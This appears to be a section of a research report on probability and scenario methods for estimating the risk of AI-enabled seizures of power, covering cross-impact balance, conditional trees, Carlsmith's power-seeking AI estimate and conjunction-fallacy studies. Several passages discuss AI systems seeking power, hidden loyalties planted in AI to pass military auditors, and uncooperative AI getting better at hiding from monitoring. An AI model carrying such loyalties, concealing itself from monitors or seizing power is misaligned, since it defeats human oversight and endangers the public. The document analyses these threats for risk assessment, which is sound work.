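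Repeated updating doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Weimer-Jehle defines the weight of a consistent scenario as the number of starting scenarios that end in it. If the analyst changes all inconsistent factors at once, scenarios 2 and 3 alternate forever, as do 6 and 7, and each consistent scenario has a weight of two. If she changes only the most inconsistent factor in each round, the loops disappear and each consistent scenario has a weight of four. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the choice of updating rule can change the weights and the loops, but not the list of consistent scenarios.

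Some users still read the weights as probabilities. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, picks the consistent scenario with the highest weight in each period and calls the resulting chain the most probable path. In the example, this reading would make "all three" as likely as "none", although the joint distribution gives them probabilities of 0.056 and 0.504 respectively. Zhao notices that a symmetric matrix gives equal weight to the best and worst extremes, and suggests that analysts add their own weights. Those weights would again be judgements about likelihood, or about which future the analyst wants to study.

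### Objections from risk assessment

Salo and colleagues argue that the consistency rule is too strict for assessing risk. In a matrix that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, only 3 of 324 scenarios pass. Salo and colleagues also construct two matrices, one with nine scenarios and one with 27, in which none passes. They accept that the experts' scores could be blamed for such a result, but point out that the method gives experts no guidance on how to avoid it.

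Sensible scores can have the same effect. Suppose that automating the army makes the AI's loyalty harder to check, and that the legislature withdraws the machines when nobody can check that loyalty. Each of the four combinations of these two factors then breaks the rule, and updating cycles through all four. This result is informative because it shows that the situation has no stable combination. A single multiplier could not express this, because a multiplier is the same in both directions. But the forecaster's question in the example is whether each condition holds at any time in the ten years before a seizure, so a country that went through this cycle could have a "yes" for both.

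Salo and colleagues' main objection is that the analyst may miss risks in the discarded scenarios, as can happen with any small set of scenarios. In safety work, judging a dangerous system to be safe is usually a far worse mistake than adding unnecessary protection, so regulators would often rather overestimate risk than underestimate it. Salo and colleagues concede that an analyst can correct for the omission by deliberately including dangerous scenarios and making some allowance for the rest, but the method has no theory for judging whether the allowance is large enough. For analysts who want to avoid probabilities, they prefer software that searches for a set of plausible scenarios that differ from one another. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency has used scenarios of this kind.

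Defenders of cross-impact balance can answer that it was never meant to measure likelihood. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way of identifying possible stable futures. The institute plans to apply it to ten global systems, each with three to five possible states, to find combinations of states that keep each other in place. On this view, discarding "Lead alone" means the combination could occur but would not last.

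That defence is fair, and stability matters for power concentration. In the example, if all three conditions arose, each would help sustain the others, so a government might find it hard to remove any one of them. But a seizure of power can begin in an unstable scenario. A project with a temporary lead might even have a stronger motive to act, because its advantage will not last. An analyst estimating the risk of a seizure therefore needs to include unstable scenarios.

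### AI-simulated expert panels

Filling in a large matrix takes experts a long time. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint on Germany's energy transition to 2050, Ross and Ross (2026) gave the whole job to a language model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one answer on every item.

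The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three outcomes each, which gives more than 14 million possible scenarios and requires 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross converted these ratings into standard deviations, from 1.5 for the lowest confidence to 0.2 for the highest. They then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050, drawing each score at random around the panel's value and adding further random shocks.

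By 2050 the paths had shifted towards emissions in line with net zero. A second panel, in which the model played ten stakeholders such as industry and trade unions, picked one path to develop further. On that path hydrogen plays a limited role and climate policy tightens only in 2045. A third panel turned the path into figures for energy models. The second panel's choice is weak evidence that the path is likely, because the panel had instructions to prefer paths that reach net zero.

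Ross and Ross publish transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so readers can trace the stated reason for any score. But they report no comparison with a human panel, and the transcripts don't show that the scores are accurate. Five characters played by one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached their views separately. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts, but that would help only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

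Human specialists could test the model by scoring just 100 of the 1,890 cells, chosen at random, without seeing its answers. If the model's scores differed from the specialists' scores no more than the specialists' differed from one another, the model could reasonably fill in the rest. Until someone runs such a test, simulated panels are better suited to drafting a list of factors, or finding links that a human panel has overlooked, than to supplying the scores. A further difficulty for studying AI-enabled seizures of power is that the model comes from a company whose future conduct is part of what the panel has to judge.

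### Shocks and uncertain scores

A second preprint, Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, uses the same simulated panel's matrix to study how paths depart from the stable scenarios. Ross compares four kinds of simulation, with 500 runs each (and 500 for each of three variants in the second kind):

- one period has a much larger shock than the others;
- the matrix itself changes, to represent a different kind of world;
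- the scores are uncertain, and the simulation draws new ones in every period;
- random shocks continue throughout, around a fixed set of central scores.

With the central scores, updating leads from most starting points to the same scenario, which has net-zero emissions, a strong electricity grid and high investment. Ross therefore stops the updating after seven changes per period. In the simulations with one large shock, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. A rule that kept only consistent scenarios would discard these.

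High emissions in 2050 were absent or nearly absent in most of the simulations, but 2.8% of the runs with uncertain scores ended with high emissions. This result, from cross-impact balance itself, supports Salo and colleagues' worry, because a bad outcome that barely appears under the experts' best guesses can appear when the simulation allows for errors in those guesses.

The 2.8% is a frequency in the simulation, as Ross says of such shares, and not an estimate of the risk. Ross also says that many of the settings are illustrative, and that the results are neither scenario probabilities nor the cautious risk bounds that Salo and colleagues want. Some of the settings are also extreme. The spread of the scores grows sixfold between 2025 and 2050. With the standard deviations from the first preprint, a score in which the panel had least confidence would have a standard deviation of 9 by 2050,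 on a scale from −3 to 3. Most draws of that score would land at one end of the scale or the other, whatever the panel had answered.

### Why Shell refused probabilities

The dispute over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios is older than cross-impact balance. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces it to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and insisted they were hypothetical. Two corporate planners took up scenario writing. Ian Wilson at General Electric described four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities. Pierre Wack at Shell described two futures for oil without probabilities, because he thought managers already relied too heavily on statistical forecasts. Wilson later moved to the research institute SRI International and adopted Wack's approach.

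Millett lists several reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Probabilities draw attention to the most likely scenario, even though an unlikely one may present the greatest threat or opportunity. They look more precise than they are and distract from the story. Forecasts built on past trends miss sudden breaks. Teams can agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is, so asking for numbers can divide people who will have to act together.

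Shell's planners also had a more basic objection. Probabilities that add up to one require a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list possibilities that nobody has imagined. Adding "anything else" to each factor formally completes the list, but no expert can sensibly judge how "anything else" in one factor would affect "anything else" in another. The yes/no factors in the example leave no gaps, but the next step, estimating the chance of a seizure in each scenario, still has to include routes that no one has thought of.

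Millett, drawing on more than a hundred scenario projects, favours using probabilities under certain conditions. In his experience, teams that agree to treat all scenarios equally don't do so, and drift towards the ones that suit their organisation's culture or hopes. Stating probabilities makes them look at likely scenarios they would prefer to ignore. Giving a number also makes people explain their assumptions, and they can revise the number when news arrives. Millett is not neutral, since he worked on commercial scenario software that used probabilities, and he cites no comparison of projects with and without weights.

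He recommends probability weights when an organisation has the time and money for them, understands probabilities as revisable judgements, and trusts numbers. These conditions determine whether managers will accept the weights, but their need for weights depends more on the question they want to answer.

### Derbyshire's case against probability

Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, goes further than the Shell planners. He argues that subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something, has similar problems to probability based on past frequencies, because the two are less distinct than supporters of subjective probability suggest. Forecasters usually switch to subjective probability because almost everyone accepts that past frequencies are a poor guide to a future unlike the past. Derbyshire draws on economists such as John Maynard Keynes and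 George Shackle to defend the distinction between risk, where probabilities are meaningful, and uncertainty, where they are not. He still accepts probability in some cases and sets out criteria for its appropriate use.

The concern is serious because the example's 0.30 for Lead obeys the same arithmetic as a frequency of 300 in 1,000 trials, and a reader who sees it in a table can't tell that it is a judgement. Giving a range helps, because an interval of 0 to 0.09 for the probability of all three conditions together shows how little the analyst's judgements determine it.

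But a range doesn't cover every kind of ignorance. *Answers to questions on uncertainty in geography* (Derbyshire, 2020) separates known and bounded inaccuracy from surprises that make present knowledge obsolete. A range of 1.2 to 1.8 for a multiplier expresses the first kind. If AI developed in a way that made the distinction between "one project" and "its rivals" meaningless, the multiplier would no longer make sense, and a wider range would not help.

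Despite Derbyshire's argument, a government still needs some view of the risk when it sets a budget for prevention. That need is a reason to state the view and label it as a judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement better.

### Climate scenarios without weights

Climate researchers had the same dispute in public. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published forty emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess the likelihoods, which the scenarios' authors were better placed to judge. Two of those authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that probability as natural scientists use it doesn't apply to social developments, which depend on people's choices.

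Later experience supports both sides. Many studies called a very high-emission pathway from the next generation of scenarios "business as usual", which treats it as the expected future. As Schneider had feared, readers supplied their own weights when the scenarios gave none. But emissions do depend on policy, and a government that reads a probability for high emissions may take the outcome as fixed when it is supposed to decide it.

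### Where weights are needed and where they mislead

Scenarios need probability weights when someone has to compare the total risk with a limit, the cost of preventing it, or another danger. Weights are also needed to check a forecast against historical frequencies and to update it in proportion to new evidence. A list of two consistent scenarios isn't enough for any of these calculations.

Rough weights are often enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the probability p of a seizure, and the government values avoiding a seizure at $100 billion. These figures are invented. The safeguard is worth buying if

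p × 0.5 × $100 billion > $50 million,

that is, if p is above 0.001. An analyst who is confident that the risk exceeds one in a thousand has no need to decide between 2% and 10%. She needs better weights only if the break-even point falls inside her range.

Some decisions don't require weighting the scenarios. Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* describes calculating results fully within each scenario and looking for strategies that do well in all of them. If one safeguard lowers the risk in all eight of the example's scenarios at an acceptable cost, a government can adopt it without deciding which scenario is most likely. Experts in Uncertainty warns that experts may find it hard to give probabilities within a scenario they don't believe in. Weighting the scenarios doesn't remove that difficulty, because the weighted method also needs the probability of a seizure in each one.

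In a workshop meant to widen officials' thinking, participants may stop discussing a scenario once they see a probability of 0.03 beside it, even if it is the one their department has no plan for. It makes sense to discuss the scenarios first and weight them afterwards, if at all.

Weights are most misleading when they describe the reader's own choices. A minister deciding whether to automate the police learns nothing useful from a 0.20 probability of Automated force. She might instead compare the other conditions with and without it. In the example's joint distribution, Lead and Unchecked loyalty hold together with probability 0.056 / 0.20 = 0.28 if Automated force holds, and 0.064 / 0.80 = 0.08 if it doesn't. Part of this gap exists because rapid AI progress would make all three conditions more likely. Refusing to automate would not slow that progress, so she can't conclude that it would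 cut the probability to 0.08. Her question is about cause and effect, so the directed scores of cross-impact balance are a better starting point than multipliers, although those scores can't measure how large the effect would be.

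## Conditional trees from the factors to a seizure of power

The joint distribution from the cross-impact matrix gives the probability of each combination of conditions. A conditional tree connects these combinations to the probability of a seizure of power, which is what a government wants to know. The tree starts with one factor, splits into a branch for each outcome, splits each branch again for the next factor, and ends with whether a seizure takes place. All the numbers in this section's example are invented.

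### Multiplying along one path

The chain rule gives the probability of a whole path. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of its branches, each estimated on the assumption that everything earlier on the path has happened. With L for Lead, A for Automated force, U for Unchecked loyalty and S for a seizure:

P(L and A and U and S) = P(L) × P(A | L) × P(U | L and A) × P(S | L and A and U)

In the example, Lead has a probability of 0.30, Automated force 0.30 given Lead, and Unchecked loyalty 0.622 given both. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a seizure at 0.10 if all three conditions hold. The path then has a probability of

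0.30 × 0.30 × 0.622 × 0.10 = 0.0056, or 0.56%.

Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead would have given her 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.15%, about a quarter as much. Conditioning each factor only on the one before it is also a mistake. Unchecked loyalty has a probability of 0.50 given Automated force, and using that figure without considering Lead would give 0.45%.

The factors can come in any order. Starting with Unchecked loyalty, then Automated force, then Lead gives 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.56, which is again 0.056 before the final branch. The analyst can therefore choose the order that makes the questions easiest to answer.

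Earlier branches matter even when one condition does nothing to cause the next. When the analyst set Lead at 0.30, she gave a weight of one third to the view that AI research will feed on itself, which makes Lead 60% likely. If Lead does arise, she should trust that view more. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises its weight to

(1/3 × 0.60) / 0.30 = 2/3.

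Suppose she thinks Automated force has a probability of 0.40 on that view and 0.10 on the other, in which competition continues as before. With her original weights, its probability is 1/3 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.20. With the revised weights, it is 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Both figures match the matrix. The whole increase comes from what she would learn from Lead about the pace of AI. If she reached the second branch with her original weights, she would answer 0.20 again.

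### The total over all eight scenarios

A seizure can also happen when only some or none of the conditions hold. Suppose the analyst puts its probability at 2% if two conditions hold, 0.3% if one does and 0.05% if none do.

| Conditions that hold | Probability | Chance of a seizure | Contribution to the total | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.056 | 10% | 0.560% | 58% |
| Two | 0.142 | 2% | 0.284% | 30% |
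| One | 0.298 | 0.3% | 0.089% | 9% |
| None | 0.504 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 3% |
| Total | 1.000 | | **0.96%** | 100% |

The example's first total is therefore 0.96% over ten years. The six mixed scenarios, in which one or two of the three conditions hold, account for 39% of it, although cross-impact balance discarded all six as inconsistent. An analyst who followed only the path where all three conditions hold would report 0.56% and miss more than two fifths of the risk.

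If the factors were independent, the total would be 0.58%. As in the traveller's case, the links between them raise the total because each further condition adds more risk than the one before. The first adds 0.25 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 8.

The pairwise judgements allow the probability that all three conditions hold, t, to be anything from 0 to 0.09. Across that range the total runs from 0.69% to 1.12%:

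P(seizure) = 0.00687 + 0.0485 × t

The total rises with t only because the chance of a seizure when all three conditions hold is high enough. If that chance were below about 5.2%, a higher t would lower the total, because it makes it less likely that exactly two conditions hold.

This range covers only the uncertainty about how the conditions combine. The chances of a seizure under each combination are at least as uncertain. Raising the chance with two conditions from 2% to 4% adds 0.28 percentage points to the total, the same as raising the chance with all three from 10% to 15%. An analyst should therefore consider the scenarios with two conditions as carefully as the one with all three.

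Giving all three of those scenarios the same 2% is a simplification, because an automated army whose loyalty nobody can check seems more dangerous than one that outsiders can inspect. If the analyst gave 4% to the scenario with the uncheckable army and 1% to each of the other two, the total would barely change, to 0.95%, but she would know much better which combination a government should worry about.

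### Separating the attempt from its success

The last branch contains two questions. Somebody has to try to seize power, and the attempt has to work:

P(seizure | scenario) = P(attempt | scenario) × P(success | attempt and scenario)

"Attempt" here means at least one attempt in the ten years, and "success" means that at least one succeeds. These invented figures give the same chances of a seizure as before:

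| Conditions that hold | Attempt | Success given an attempt | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Two | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| One | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| None | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The probability-weighted chance of an attempt across the scenarios is 3.7%, and about one attempt in four ends in a seizure. The scenario with all three conditions accounts for 58% of seizures but only 31% of attempts. A failed attempt in a country with none of the conditions would therefore be poor evidence about the most likely seizures, which occur where all three conditions hold.

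The split helps when different evidence bears on the two parts. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe other soldiers already support it, which is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. A minority of the army can therefore be enough. Davidson thinks the same could be true of an automated force. If 10% of it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win.

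Davidson also thinks a company might find it too hard to gain control of an army's weapons. The army would probably run them with hundreds of specialised systems rather than directly with a general-purpose AI model, and the company would have to get its hidden loyalty into each system past military reviewers. All of this evidence is about whether an attempt would succeed, so it doesn't show whether a company head would want to try.

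Separating the chance of an attempt from the chance of success also helps a government choose safeguards, since some deter plotters and others defeat them. But the two effects are hard to separate, because people are more likely to try when they expect to win. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of success when all three conditions hold, from 50% to 25%. If the chance of an attempt stays the same, the chance of a seizure falls from 10% to 5%. If would-be plotters notice the safeguard and the chance of an attempt halves too, the chance of a seizure falls to 2.5%.

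For the same reason, the analyst should estimate the chance of success for the people who would actually try. Those who expect to fail mostly don't try, so an estimate for a typical general or company head would be too low.

The split adds little when power shifts gradually, because there may be no visible moment of decision. If observers only agree that there was an attempt once it has succeeded, the success rate will be close to 100% and nearly all the uncertainty will be in the first branch.

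### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known published tree of this kind concerns AI systems that take power for themselves. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

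| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how it could gain power over people | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
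| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth and fifth premises roughly separate attempt from success. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

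He did not claim much precision. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He published numbers because he thought phrases like "significant risk" would make it harder for people to disagree productively.

Twelve of his reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. One reviewer arrived at 0.00002% and another at 65%, mainly because they disagreed about the third premise (0.1% versus 75%) and the fifth (0.5% versus 95%). Both gave about 75% to the first premise, which concerns when powerful AI will arrive, and 98% to the last, so debating AI timelines would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

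In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, put the overall probability at 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, which concern whether the technology would be dangerous, and much lower ones to each of the last three, which concern whether that danger would end in catastrophe.

A shared tree reveals disagreements of this kind only if its branches suit everyone. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on a forecaster's work with her colleague Rajashree Agrawal, argues that people often disagree because they use different basic concepts. One person may rely on a general idea of how competent institutions are, while another judges separately how a government would cope with each crisis. The post suggests that each person should make forecasts on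 the other's tree, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute has compared people's answers to a common set of questions. For a seizure of power, one analyst might build a tree around who commands the army, and another around who can switch off the data centres. Each could then forecast on the other's tree and find branches she had never considered.

### Do long chains force estimates down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a common misuse of such trees the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his criticism, which has three main parts:

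- People multiply ordinary probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't revise their views enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have come true.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there may be other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed the stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged Trump's chances at the later stages without imagining how much he would have learned from watching Trump pass the earlier ones.

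A six-stage example illustrates the third problem. If each stage deserves a probability of 0.9, the outcome has a probability of 0.53. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 0.8 gets 0.26, about half as much, although no single estimate looks badly wrong.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, an absolutely ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the result had been above a threshold he set beforehand. But he conceded that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after several surprises, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

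He defends the method in general by noting that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will pass each step toward a purchase, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly. That comparison is only partly reassuring for rare political events. Nobody will ever be able to correct the estimated probability of a seizure given all three conditions the way a company that sees thousands of visitors can correct its estimate for each step within weeks.

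Carlsmith accepts that the fallacy is a real danger. He also accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. But he points out that a direct guess can hide the number of things that have to go wrong, and that some events do require many steps. He rewrote his argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each premise was a reason why things would turn out well. Their results agree with the original estimate too, but they are weak evidence, since by then he was used to thinking about the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

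The reviewers' figures add a little evidence. The reviewer who gave 65% overall assigned the premises probabilities that multiply to only 44%, so he evidently saw routes that the tree leaves out or distrusted the multiplication. The superforecasters' group figures for the premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall 1%. Part of that gap may come from combining the forecasters' answers, because multiplying a group's typical answers need not give the typical product of its members' answers. Other reviewers' overall figures match the products of their premises almost exactly.

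The criticism is weaker against the example's total than against a single long path, because the tree has only three factors before the seizure and the total includes the scenarios in which conditions are missing. The conditional probabilities also come from judgements that the analyst has already tested for coherence. The total still depends on how well she imagined learning that the conditions hold.

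Avoiding extreme probabilities can also push a total up. Suppose the analyst was uneasy about giving a seizure a 0.05% chance when none of the conditions hold, and wrote 1% instead. That scenario is the most likely of the eight, so the total would rise from 0.96% to 1.44%. Adding up many separate routes, each with a small but overestimated probability, can make almost any event look likely. A full tree contains both long chains of necessary steps, which tend to lower an estimate, and long lists of alternatives, which tend to raise it.

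It therefore makes sense to write down a direct estimate before building the tree, and to investigate any large gap. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first puts an event at 10%. She then considers a related question and works out what she would believe after each answer, which implies 13%. Inputs that would give this result are a 20% chance of "yes", with the event at 45% after a yes and 5% after a no:

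0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.13

Either 10% or 13% could be right, so the expert has to decide whether the tree includes something she had neglected or whether one of its branches is wrong.

### How a human seizure differs

Carlsmith's estimate is of little use for judging how likely people are to seize power. He explicitly excludes cases in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways, and his outcome is the permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity, not control of one country for ninety days.

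Davidson has described the two dangers in parallel, in three steps each:

| Step | AI takes power for itself | People take power with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The shared step makes the two risks rise and fall together, since both become less likely if superhuman AI never arrives. At the second step, they partly diverge. If developers learn to make AI do exactly what they want, Carlsmith's third premise becomes less likely, but a small group that controls such an AI can rely on it more. An analyst who copied Carlsmith's 40% into a tree for human seizures would have the wrong number and might also get the direction of the effect wrong.

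Doubts about alignment could also lower the chance of an attempt, if the people in charge take them seriously. In the AXRP interview, Davidson agrees that someone who wanted to stage a coup with his company's AI would probably have to push it into the army faster than his rivals pushed theirs. A company head who suspected that the AI was misaligned might hesitate to do that.

The example's tree differs slightly from Davidson's. It has no branch for superhuman AI, since a less capable system might be enough to run an automated police force. It splits his second step between Lead and Unchecked loyalty, and Automated force makes the third step easier.

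### Published figures for the whole event

In the same interview, in August 2025, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI itself, and called the number "very made up". He thought the risk of a leader seizing further power was greater in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia.

His explanation amounts to a short tree. He considers it fairly likely that a handful of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that those executives will want somewhat more power. He considers two further steps less likely and suggested 40% for each: that a key executive decides to do something truly egregious, and that the plan then works. Together these two give 16%, so the earlier steps would need a combined probability of about 60%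 to bring the total to 10%.

While explaining this, he wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or the government might stage the coup and perhaps he should add the probabilities of the two routes. Adding them is correct only if the two routes can't both happen. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.90² = 19%. If they were positively correlated, for example because both depend on how fast AI improves, the total would be below 19%.

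Davidson set no deadline, which makes the 10% hard to compare with other forecasts. If he meant ten years, the yearly chance would be about 1%, but if he meant fifty, it would be about 0.2%, or 2.1% over ten years. The figure is also one person's estimate, made while thinking aloud in an interview, so it shows what a leading researcher on the subject believed but is weak evidence about the risk itself. It can't confirm or refute the example's 0.96%, which describes an unnamed country and rests on invented inputs.

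EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* presents a 2026 model of a contest between AI systems that cooperate with people and systems that don't. Humans and cooperative AI produce more cooperative AI, along with some uncooperative AI by accident, and they improve the technology for monitoring it. Uncooperative AI produces more of its own kind and gets better at hiding. With the research group's best-guess settings, uncooperative AI ends up with about 25% of AI labour, which is a share and not a probability. Small changes to the settings lead to a full takeover by AI.

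The model does not include a person who wants power. An AI that faithfully helped its owner stage a coup might count as cooperative. EleutherAI leaves open whether uncooperative systems spread more easily than cooperative ones, and its central settings give neither an advantage.

An analyst could still borrow part of the model's structure for Unchecked loyalty, because that factor also depends on a race between monitoring and concealment. For example, she could ask how fast auditors' ability to detect hidden behaviour would have to improve to keep up with more complex systems. But EleutherAI's settings describe misbehaviour that arises by accident or spreads by itself. A company head who plants a loyalty on purpose can test it against the auditors' methods before they see the system, so the analyst would have to estimate separately how likely the auditors are to find it.

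## How vivid stories and added detail distort the weights

The probabilities in a conditional tree are judgements, and people often judge a future by how easily they can picture it. Stories such as Forethought's and 80,000 Hours' make a seizure of power easy to picture. Readers and analysts can go wrong in three ways:

- **Conjunction error:** someone judges a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts.
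- **Imagination effect:** someone judges an outcome more probable after picturing it, without having learned anything new about it.
- **Anchoring:** someone starts from the first story or number she meets and stays too close to it.

A conjunction error breaks a law of probability, so simple arithmetic can reveal it. The other two are harder to catch because probabilities can be coherent and still be too high.

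### The cost of eight details

An extra detail can never make a story more probable. Forethought's story of Dr. Nathan Reeves contains at least eight. The government centralises AI development, and Reeves gets to run the project. He decides to plant a hidden loyalty, and nobody finds it. The loyalty carries over into later systems, the army buys combat robots, those robots run on his systems, and he finally uses them. Suppose each detail has a probability of 0.80 given the ones before it, an invented and probably generous figure. The whole story then has a probability of

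0.80⁸ ≈ 0.17.

A reader who finds every step believable may think the whole story is likely, even though it would be wrong about five times in six.

The 17% applies only to this story, and power could also be seized in other ways. Yudkowsky, who criticised long chains for pushing estimates down, also warned of the opposite mistake. *Burdensome Details* describes futurists who invent plausible, detailed histories of the future, and readers who accept many unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong. The two warnings are compatible because adding a detail always lowers the probability of the story, but lowers the probability of the outcome only if the outcome can't happen without that detail.

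### Professional forecasters on Poland

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems to see whether they respect this rule (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). The study closest to scenario work took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

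One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, both in that year. The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. People gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one, even though relations are suspended in every future where both events happen.

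Two other pairs of questions gave similar results. The forecasters gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to that drop combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students in Canada, the average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller for oil because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, the details most likely to mislead are causes that readers would not have thought of themselves. The same seems to hold for motives. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a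 drug addict. The share was 50% when the possibility also gave his motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. Any story about a seizure of power needs a character with a reason to attempt it, so it is likely to have this effect even if its writer makes no claim about how common such motives are.

### Did the question teach the forecasters something?

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. A defender could argue that the longer version was informative. Perhaps the group with the short question had overlooked a realistic danger, an invasion of Poland, and anyone reminded of it would have been right to give a higher estimate. In that case, the error was the short-question group's estimate of 0.14%, which was too low.

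The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, though not which was less accurate. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities below 1%.

The objection matters for AI-enabled seizures of power because forecasters may well have overlooked some routes. If a panel gives a story a higher probability than the seizure it ends in, the analyst should check whether the story contains a route the panel had missed before lowering the story's probability. If it does, she should raise the estimate for a seizure.

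### The objection about wording

In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well an answer fits Linda instead of how probable it is. Without the description of her character, almost everyone answered correctly.

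Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in several ways:

- They had 119 students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, so that nobody had to choose between the two. The error rate was 82%.
- They changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. On the same kind of scale, 57% of 75 students still made the error.
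- They gave doctors similar problems about patients' symptoms, and 91% of the rankings broke the rule. When they asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

Wording therefore explains part of the effect but probably not most of it. It also poorly explains the Istanbul result, because a forecaster who never saw the longer version had no reason to read "a suspension" as "a suspension without an invasion".

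Other psychologists have objected that "probable" can mean plausible or believable in ordinary speech, and that people try to work out what a questioner wants to know. Someone who takes the question to be "what is Linda up to these days?" might sensibly prefer the more informative answer. But the error also appears when nobody mentions probability. Tversky and Kahneman let students bet on a sequence of colours from rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could choose red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does too, but 65% of the students playing for a real $25 chose it, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the die's.

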